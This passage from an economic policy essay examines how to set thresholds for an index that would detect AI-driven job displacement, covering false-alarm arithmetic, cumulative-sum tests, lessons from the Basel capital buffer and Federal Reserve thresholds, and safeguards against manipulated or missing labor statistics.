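| Employment, hiring and postings rise by 2 each | 33% | 38% |
| Employment and hiring rise by 3 each | 33% | 8% |
| One score rises by 6 | 33% | 2% |

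The last row looks like a data fault, and the three-of-four rule is clearly better there. But the third row could be a real hiring freeze in which employers keep advertising jobs they don't intend to fill, and the three-of-four rule would nearly always miss it.

A reasonable compromise is to average the scores but cap each one at 3. A single faulty series could then add no more than 0.75 to the index, and the chance of a signal in the last row would fall from 33% to about 4%.

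### False alarms over ten years

A 1% monthly rate sounds strict, but a monthly index has 120 chances to go wrong in ten years. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.99¹²⁰ = 70%

To bring that down to 10%, the monthly rate has to be about 0.09%, which raises the threshold for the average from 1.84 to 2.47. The higher threshold makes the index much less sensitive. If AI raised all four scores by 1.5, the chance of a signal in a given month would be 11%, compared with 33% at the lower threshold.

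This arithmetic doesn't hold for smoothed data, because neighboring readings share most of their data. With a 1% monthly false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years is about 60% for a three-month average of independent monthly noise and about a third for 12-month changes. The expected number of false-alarm months is still 1.2 in each case, but they come in clusters. Requiring two signals in a row before acting therefore adds little protection if the second reading reuses eleven twelfths of the data behind the first.

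The smoothing must also work in real time, using only data available at that point. The San Francisco Fed's *Recession Prediction on the Clock* first estimates a historical trend by averaging data from before and after each month, then switches to a method that uses only past data for its predictions. A designer who calibrated a threshold with the first method but published an index smoothed with the second would get the wrong false-alarm rate.

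Short records also cause an error in the opposite direction. The calculations so far treat the pre-ChatGPT average and standard deviation as known. If they are estimated from only four independent observations, a score that should occur 1% of the time will occur about 6% of the time.

Simulation can handle these problems together. The designer would:

1. Cut the pre-ChatGPT data into blocks of, say, 24 consecutive months, keeping the four components together so that their correlation survives.
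2. Draw blocks at random and join them into an artificial ten-year history.
3. Re-estimate the averages and standard deviations from a short stretch of that history, then calculate the index exactly as it would be published, with its smoothing and publication delays.
4. Record the highest reading, and repeat the whole procedure 10,000 times.

The threshold is the value that 1,000 of the 10,000 highest readings exceed, so the chance of a false alarm in the simulated world is 10% per decade.

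It may not do so in the real one. Evans and colleagues generated 404 simulated recessions from five real ones, but this procedure's baseline covers less than five years and contains only one recession, a very unusual one. Resampling that baseline cannot produce a slump like the one in 2001, which hit technology companies. Matching today's exposure scores to older household surveys would add ordinary recessions, but only for the components those surveys cover.

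### Detecting something that has not happened

The index's detection rate is the share of events that give a signal. Because there are no past episodes of AI displacement, a designer who wants to estimate this rate has to simulate events or use events from other settings.

The first approach adds artificial job losses to past data. Suppose AI removes 11,000 jobs a month, Goldman's estimate of the net drag in mid-2026, all held by young workers in exposed occupations. If the payroll sample's proportions hold nationally, there are about 6.5 million such workers, so the losses equal 2% of them in a year. With a standard deviation of 6 points, the employment score rises by only about 0.3. If the other three scores rise by the same amount, the chance of a signal in a given month rises only from 1% to about 3%, even at the more sensitive threshold of 1.84.

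All four scores would have to rise by about 2.5 to give an 80% chance of a signal in a given month. For employment, with a standard deviation of 6 points, that means a relative fall of 15 points in one year, or roughly a million jobs. If the standard deviation were 2 points, a loss of about 325,000 jobs would be enough. The pandemic months in the baseline therefore affect the index's sensitivity more than the choice between averaging and voting does.

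To estimate the number of benefit claims, the designer must also assume how many of the lost jobs are layoffs and how many are jobs that employers never opened. In the six-employer test by Hyman and colleagues, about 58% of the people laid off filed for benefits. At that rate, a thousand layoffs would add about 580 claims, while a thousand jobs never opened would add almost none. The detection rate for the whole index therefore depends on the split the designer assumes.

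Artificial losses reliably show how large a disruption must be to stand out from the noise, but their main weakness is that the designer chooses the pattern of the disruption. If real displacement mostly affects workers in their forties, the trial index will miss it, and no simulation built around young workers would reveal that.

The second approach uses real events. Import competition from China is an attractive stand-in because it was large and researchers can measure each industry's exposure to it. But it mostly hit manufacturing, often through factory closures that put many people in one place out of work at once, so it tests the claims component well and the hiring component poorly. Anthropic's economists add that the scale of the job losses from Chinese imports is still disputed and that studies of industrial robots reach opposing conclusions. Calculating a detection rate requires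 a list of events that should have produced a signal, and that list is uncertain here.

Earlier automation is more similar to AI, since computers also took over office tasks. Briggs's 25 disrupted occupations could serve as a test set. However, researchers know those occupations because they declined, so testing on them alone would show how often an index detects real displacement but not how often it raises false alarms. A fair test would also include occupations that people expected to decline but that didn't. Anthropic mentions a good candidate, a well-known attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable, but a decade later most of them had kept growing at a healthy rate. An index built on those scores should not have triggered for most of them.

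Borrowed events are better for checking whether the assumed pattern is plausible, while artificial losses give a better measure of sensitivity. A designer could use both and publish the result next to the threshold as a minimum detectable loss, in jobs per year. Readers would then know that several hundred thousand jobs could be lost without triggering the trial index.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

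A 10% chance of a false alarm per decade is a convention, with no particular claim to be the right amount of caution. The costs of the two kinds of error give a better basis. Let *p* be the probability that displacement is under way, *C*f the cost of acting when it is not, and *C*m the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*f, and waiting has an expected cost of *p* × *C*m. Acting is cheaper when:

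*p* > *C*f ÷ (*C*f + *C*m)

If a false alarm would waste $12 billion and a miss would cause $36 billion of avoidable harm, the government should act once the probability passes 25%. *C*m includes only harm that the aid would have prevented, so it is much harder to estimate than the cost of a false alarm.

To apply this rule, we first have to convert a signal into a probability. Suppose displacement occurs in 2% of months, and the index detects 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 2% of normal months. Out of 10,000 months, 200 would have displacement, and the index would signal in 160 of them. It would also signal in 196 of the 9,800 normal months. The probability of displacement after a signal is therefore 160 ÷ 356, or 45%.

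That result depends heavily on the starting probability:

| Probability before the signal | Probability after it |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 17% |
| 2% | 45% |
| 5% | 68% |
| 10% | 82% |

The starting probability of a recession can be estimated from past recessions, but the starting probability of AI displacement is a judgment, and informed people could defend any row of the table. Someone who starts at 0.5% would not act on this signal under the 25% rule, while people who start at the table's other figures would. Better data on false alarms would not settle their disagreement.

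The 45% is also an average over all signals, strong and weak. Employ America's *Even if Sahm rules might not be right this time* objects to treating one side of a threshold as safe and the other as dangerous, and the trial index supports the objection. To detect 80% of cases with 2% false alarms, its threshold would be 1.62 and displacement would have to raise the average score by about 2.3. Under those assumptions, each reading has its own probability, again starting from 2%:

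| Reading | Probability of displacement |
|---|---|
| 1.40 | 5% |
| 1.62 (the threshold) | 11% |
| 2.00 | 32% |
| 2.50 | 75% |

A reading just over the threshold therefore means an 11% probability, well below the 25% needed to act. The cost rule implies a higher threshold of about 1.9. If a miss cost nine times as much as a false alarm, the government should act at 10%, and the threshold would be about 1.6. If the two cost the same, it would be about 2.2. One index can therefore have several thresholds, each suited to an action with its own costs, and none of them needs to mark the point where displacement begins.

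These probabilities are less exact than they look because they assume that displacement would raise the scores by a known amount, which comes from artificial losses, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, which the pandemic data do not.

### Small changes that last

A threshold on the latest reading ignores earlier readings. If AI raised the index by half a standard deviation and kept it there for years, almost every reading would look normal by itself. The Sahm rule has the same problem with a slow rise in unemployment.

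Factories use a method called a cumulative-sum test to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment. Each month, the test adds the latest score to a running total, after subtracting an allowance for ordinary noise. The total can't go below zero:

New total = the larger of zero and (old total + latest score − allowance)

Each month's score, minus an allowance of 0.25, is added to a running total that starts at zero. Monthly scores of 0.9, −0.3, 0.7 and 0.5 bring the total to 0.65, 0.10, 0.55 and 0.80. The total keeps falling back toward zero in normal times, but if a small change persists, it climbs until it crosses its own threshold.

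The table compares this test with an ordinary threshold. Both have a 10% chance of a false alarm in ten years, with thresholds of 8.8 for the running total and 3.1 for a single reading. Here the unit is one standard deviation of the whole index, and the allowance is 0.25, half the smallest shift in the table.

| Lasting rise in the index | Average wait, single reading | Average wait, cumulative sum |
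|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 234 months | 32 months |
| 1 standard deviation | 60 months | 12 months |
| 3 standard deviations | 2 months | 4 months |

The ordinary threshold detects a sudden shock slightly faster than the cumulative sum does, but it would take almost 20 years on average to detect a small, lasting change, compared with less than three for the cumulative sum. An index could run both tests, with a stricter trigger level for each to keep the combined false-alarm rate at 10%.

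The waits in the table are calculated for independent monthly readings, so the running total has to use month-to-month changes in the gaps. With 12-month changes, it would count each month's change twelve times. Monthly changes are noisier, so a given loss of jobs is a smaller shift when measured in standard deviations.

A cumulative-sum test is also very sensitive to the baseline the designer chooses, because a small error in the baseline average adds up just as a real change does. In Stanford's payroll data, the relative employment of exposed young workers was already falling from mid-2020, about as fast as it did after ChatGPT's release. With a baseline of no change, as in 2018 and 2019, the total would have started climbing more than two years before ChatGPT came out, but with the 2020 to 2022 decline as the baseline, it would have stayed close to zero until June 2026, because the fall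 has been slightly slower since that period. The designer has to choose between these baselines before calculating the first reading, and can't tell from the payroll records alone which one is right.

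## Linking thresholds to policy responses

European bank regulators have worked since 2014 with an index that has preset thresholds and a matching response, and they are free to overrule it. The countercyclical capital buffer makes banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money when credit grows unusually fast, so that they can absorb losses and keep lending in a crisis. The formula compares private-sector credit with GDP:

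Gap = credit as a percentage of GDP − its long-term trend

Guide = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

The guide is zero when the gap is below 2 points, rises linearly to 2.5% at 10 points, and stays at 2.5% above that. These are percentages of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A gap of 6 points gives 2.5% × (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 1.25%.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains the two thresholds. Banks get up to a year to raise the capital, so the lower threshold had to be one that the gap would pass two to three years before a crisis, but not in normal times. The upper threshold had to be one that the gap would pass before the worst crises. In the UK, the gap reached 2.8 points in the third quarter of 2004, three years before the banking crisis, and 10 points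 in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, British banks would not have had to hold the full buffer until the quarter the crisis began.

An authority may set a different buffer if it explains its reasons in public. One good reason is that the gap also widens when GDP falls, which is a bad time to ask banks for more capital. The guide can also fail to signal a crisis that comes from abroad. German credit was about 11 points below its trend in the year before the country's banks got into trouble in 2007. The guide is also a poor way to decide when to release the buffer. The UK gap kept rising during the crisis, to 23.8 points in early 2009, so the formula would have held the buffer at its maximum when banks needed to use it. The Committee therefore advises authorities to release the buffer promptly when other evidence, such as bank losses or market prices, points to stress.

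European authorities have mostly not followed the guide. Döme and Sigmund (2025), in *From Official Guidelines to Practice*, examined decisions from 2014 to 2023 and found that neither the guide nor the extra indicators that European officials recommend explained them. Herz and Keller (2023), in *How Do Regulators Set the Countercyclical Capital Buffer?*, reached a similar result and called it a puzzle. The most important factor in Döme and Sigmund's data was whether a country had chosen to keep some buffer in normal times. Many countries had a negative gap between 2015 and 2019, so they had built up little capital to release when the pandemic arrived. By March 2026, 17 European countries had adopted a positive buffer for normal times, according to the *Annual Report 2025* of the ESRB, the European Union's board for monitoring risks to the financial system.

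The formula might have done better before 2008. Döme and Sigmund estimate that it would have given European banks about €289 billion of extra capital by 2006, more than the €240 billion that EU governments later spent supporting financial institutions. Comparing these totals overstates the benefit, because in 2006 the formula would have set the maximum buffer in Spain and none in Germany, and a Spanish bank's capital could not have covered a German bank's losses.

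### An unreliable latest reading

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011), in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, found that revisions to the US gap were about as large as the gap itself. The credit and GDP figures changed little. Most of the revision came from the trend, which is hard to estimate for the latest quarter without later data. When the Committee's own method initially placed the gap in the top tenth of its range, later data confirmed this only 40% of the time. Edge and Meisenzahl calculate that imposing a 2% buffer in response to one such reading, in late 2001, could have cut bank lending by $45 billion to $141 billion as the economy came out of a recession.

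A reasonable reply to critics, made in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, is that the gap has been a robust single indicator of financial vulnerability across many countries and crises. Giese also found that Edge and Meisenzahl's criticism did not seem important for the UK. Edge and Meisenzahl count a false alarm when a later estimate of the gap is lower, whether or not a crisis followed. The Committee tested its thresholds on trends calculated only from earlier quarters, so the gap's record of predicting crises already includes most of this error.

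An AI index has no such record. If it measures how far employment has departed from an estimated trend, the trigger will depend on the latest reading, which is also the least reliable. A law could fix the baseline instead, but it would then need to set a date for reviewing that baseline.

### Binding triggers, guides and reviews

| Design | Example | What follows a signal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
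| Binding trigger | Extended Benefits | Payments start by law | Errors also release money |
| Guide | Capital buffer | The authority follows the guide or explains why not | Almost any signal can be explained away |
| Review trigger | Federal Reserve's 6.5% unemployment threshold | Officials reconsider their policy | Nothing may change |

The Federal Reserve used a review trigger after the 2007–2009 recession. It said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and expected inflation stayed low. In the Fed's *Transcript of Chairman Bernanke's Press Conference* (2013), Bernanke stressed that these numbers were "thresholds, not triggers". He considered the unemployment rate, then 7%, the best single indicator of the labor market, but wanted to check hiring, quits, vacancies, participation and wages before raising rates. The Fed did not raise rates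 until December 2015, when unemployment was about 5%.

The Bank of England had a similar threshold of 7%. Its governor, Mark Carney, explained that a serious inflation risk would cancel the threshold, but even that would only prompt officials to think again. A witness in the UK Parliament's *Uncorrected Transcript of Oral Evidence* objected that insisting 7% was not a trigger had made it less clear and less important.

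Central banks can use a trigger that only starts a review because they meet every few weeks and can act the same day. A legislature may take months to act after a review, and someone who has lost a job cannot budget around aid that might not come. A review trigger for aid therefore needs a deadline and a named official who must respond by then.

Experience with the capital buffer suggests that a duty to explain is also a weak constraint. It could be stronger if aid began by default. For example, extra training places could open 30 days after a signal unless a named official published a refusal with reasons. The choice of official would matter, since Döme and Sigmund found that how a country funds its bank supervisors was related to its buffer decisions.

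A sensible combination would tie binding triggers for aid to ordinary unemployment, which has a long record and does not require anyone to establish why jobs were lost. An untested AI index could guide extra help to exposed workers and trigger a review of any more drastic measures.

### Matching the response to the cost of a false alarm

Applying the cost rule to the trial index gives each response its own threshold. The costs in the table are invented, and the starting probability of displacement is again 2%.

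| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Avoidable harm from a miss | Probability needed | Threshold | Chance of a signal in a normal month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra surveys and claims staff | $0.25 billion | $6 billion | 4% | 1.3 | 5% |
| Longer benefits | $12 billion | $36 billion | 25% | 1.9 | 0.8% |
| New taxes or limits on AI deployment | $150 billion | $50 billion | 75% | 2.5 | 0.08% |

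The trial reading of 1.4 would trigger only the preparations. At that threshold the index would give false alarms in about six months of every ten years, which is tolerable when the result is a larger survey and some underused trained staff. The larger survey would also improve the next decision, because quadrupling the number of young workers in the sample would halve the sampling error in their hiring rate.

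Longer unemployment benefits come next because setting the wrong length seems to do limited damage. *The Macro Effects of Unemployment Benefit Extensions* (Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis, 2019) studies states where errors in the unemployment figures available at the time made benefits longer or shorter than they should have been. These errors had little effect on state labor markets. The paper estimates that all the benefit extensions around the 2007–2009 recession raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points.

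A mistaken tax or limit on deployment could cost far more, because firms may cancel investments and not resume them after the government reverses course. Waiting for strong evidence also risks avoidable harm. If a miss caused $450 billion of that harm instead of $50 billion, the same rule would justify a limit at a probability of 25%. People who disagree about limits may therefore disagree about the size of the harm rather than about the index.

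Increases in the capital buffer burden banks, so regulators give them up to 12 months' notice, while reductions take effect at once. An AI trigger could likewise start payments to workers immediately but give firms several months to prepare for a tax.

Its other lesson is to keep some protection in place even without a signal. A later document from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision reports that authorities that kept a positive buffer in normal times valued having capital they could release in sudden shocks, including those unrelated to credit. States could similarly keep spare capacity for processing claims, since an index built around young office workers might miss the first large wave of job losses.

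### Persistence and gradual scales

A persistence requirement delays action until a signal has lasted for a set time. Suppose an index gives a false alarm in 2% of normal months and detects displacement in 80% of the months when it is happening. If the readings were independent, requiring two signals in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.04%, but the chance of acting within the first two months of displacement would be 64%. Consecutive readings of 12-month changes are not independent because the periods overlap, so confirmation from another source would give more protection. One such source is the wage records that employers file with states for unemployment insurance, which arrive slowly but cover most employees.

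Separate thresholds for starting and stopping aid prevent rapid switching. If an index read 2.0, 1.8, 2.0, 1.7 and 1.2 over five months, with a single threshold of 1.9, aid would start, stop, start again and stop again. If aid started at 1.9 but stopped only below 1.3, it would run without a break until the fifth month.

A gradual scale makes small errors less important. An index could add weeks of benefits in proportion to its reading between 1.5 and 2.5:

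Extra weeks = 26 × (reading − 1.5)

A revision from 1.88 to 1.92 would then add about one week, whereas a single threshold at 1.9 would add all 26. But the scale also pays some aid at readings too low to justify aid under the cost rule, and it does little to limit the effect of large errors. Edge and Meisenzahl found revisions with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. On the sloping part of the Basel formula, a revision of that size changes the buffer by about 1.5 percentage points, out of a maximum of 2.5.

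### Off rules and permanent losses

The trial index would be a poor guide for deciding when to end aid. Suppose employment in exposed occupations falls from 100 to 85 in a year and stays there. A year later, the 12-month change is zero and the index is back to normal, although employment is still at 85. The decision to end aid should therefore depend on the level of employment, for example on whether it has recovered to 95.

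If the jobs never return, that condition would never be met and the temporary aid would become permanent by accident, so the law needs another way to end it. For example, after two years below 95, the program could stop offering extra weeks to new claimants and move them to retraining, wage insurance or, for people close to retirement, payments until their pensions start. Those already receiving benefits would finish the weeks they had been promised. Two years cannot prove that a loss is permanent, so the program should be able to reopen if hiring in those occupations picks up and then falls again.

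A fixed expiry date would be simpler but would risk the lapses that repeatedly interrupted Congress's benefit extensions. If lawmakers miss the review, payments could continue at a slowly declining rate. Taxes and limits on deployment could instead expire unless lawmakers renew them.

If a limit works, displacement slows and the index falls. An off rule based on the index would then lift the limit, and displacement could resume. To avoid this, officials would have to estimate what firms would do without the limit, perhaps by lifting it in a few industries first.

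### What can corrupt a trigger

Firms could avoid setting off a trigger by relabeling layoffs. Suppose a tax began once employers attributed 20,000 job cuts to AI in a month. If the count would otherwise reach 20,500, a single company could prevent the tax by describing 1,000 of its cuts as restructuring. Total employment is harder to disguise, but an employer could still rename its customer service agents "client managers" or move their work to contractors. A rule could limit this by counting each worker under the occupation recorded before the law passed, and by checking payroll totals against tax records.

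AI companies could influence the exposure scores. The invented office job used earlier to explain Anthropic's measure had an observed score of 0.30. If Anthropic reclassified drafting letters from a task that Claude automates to one where it assists a person, the score would drop to 0.20 with no change in how anyone worked. To its credit, Anthropic has published data that could support policies costly to itself. But a tax tied to those data would give any company supplying them a financial interest in how it defines its categories, and a product change made for unrelated reasons could also shift the scores.

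The safest remedy is to set the exposure groups before the trigger takes effect and rely on usage data only to propose updates. If a law needs current usage data, it could require several AI companies to report it using the same definitions and to let an outside auditor inspect the underlying records.

Politicians may also try to influence the statistics. In August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, after a disappointing jobs report for July (Fortune, 2025). The dismissal shows that a president can remove the head of the agency over an unwelcome number, though it is not evidence that anyone altered the figures. The temptation to interfere would be greater if a number automatically released billions of dollars. A government might want a low reading to save money, or a high one to send out checks before an election.

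Publishing the formula and code would let outsiders recalculate each reading from the official data, but it would not reveal faults in the data. To catch those, the law could name a second source outside the agency's control, such as state unemployment claims records, and require an investigation whenever the two sources differed by more than a set amount.

### Missing months and revisions

The government shutdown that autumn did more measurable damage to the data than the dismissal.

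| Data | Effect of the shutdown |
|---|---|
| Household survey for October 2025 | No survey, and so no unemployment rate |
| Payroll survey for October | Published with November's figures on December 16 |
| Job openings for September | Separate report canceled; figures due with October's on December 9 |
| Chicago Fed index | Resumed on December 22, with data only to September |

The government did not publish an unemployment rate for October, the first time it had missed a month, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Bureau of Labor Statistics could gather October's payroll figures afterwards but not the household survey, which asks people about a particular week. McEntarfer dismissed suspicions about the gap, writing "No conspiracy here, folks". The Bureau also had to change its weighting method for November, which made the standard error of that month's unemployment rate 6% larger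 than usual.

A single missing month of data can make it unclear whether a trigger has been met. Unemployment was first reported as 4.4% for September and 4.6% for November, with no figure for October. Filling in October with the midpoint gives a three-month average of 4.50%, while repeating September's rate gives 4.47%. The Sahm rule exceeded its threshold by the same 0.03 points when it gave a false alarm in July 2024.

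The law should specify in advance how to calculate a three-month average when data are missing, and missing data should never end aid or start a tax. A simple rule would average the available months if there are at least two. With fewer, the trigger would keep its current status, and after 60 days a backup series, such as state benefit claims, would replace the missing data.

The first published figure should decide when aid starts, because waiting for the final revision could take years. If a revision lowers the reading below the threshold, people should keep the aid they have received and continue to receive it for the weeks already granted. If a revision raises the reading above the threshold, aid should start then and cover the weeks people missed. Plain mistakes, such as the swapped labels in Anthropic's chart, need separate treatment, perhaps a ten-day correction period before the first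 payment. When an agency changes its method, it should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least a year and keep the trigger tied to the old one until lawmakers approve a new threshold.
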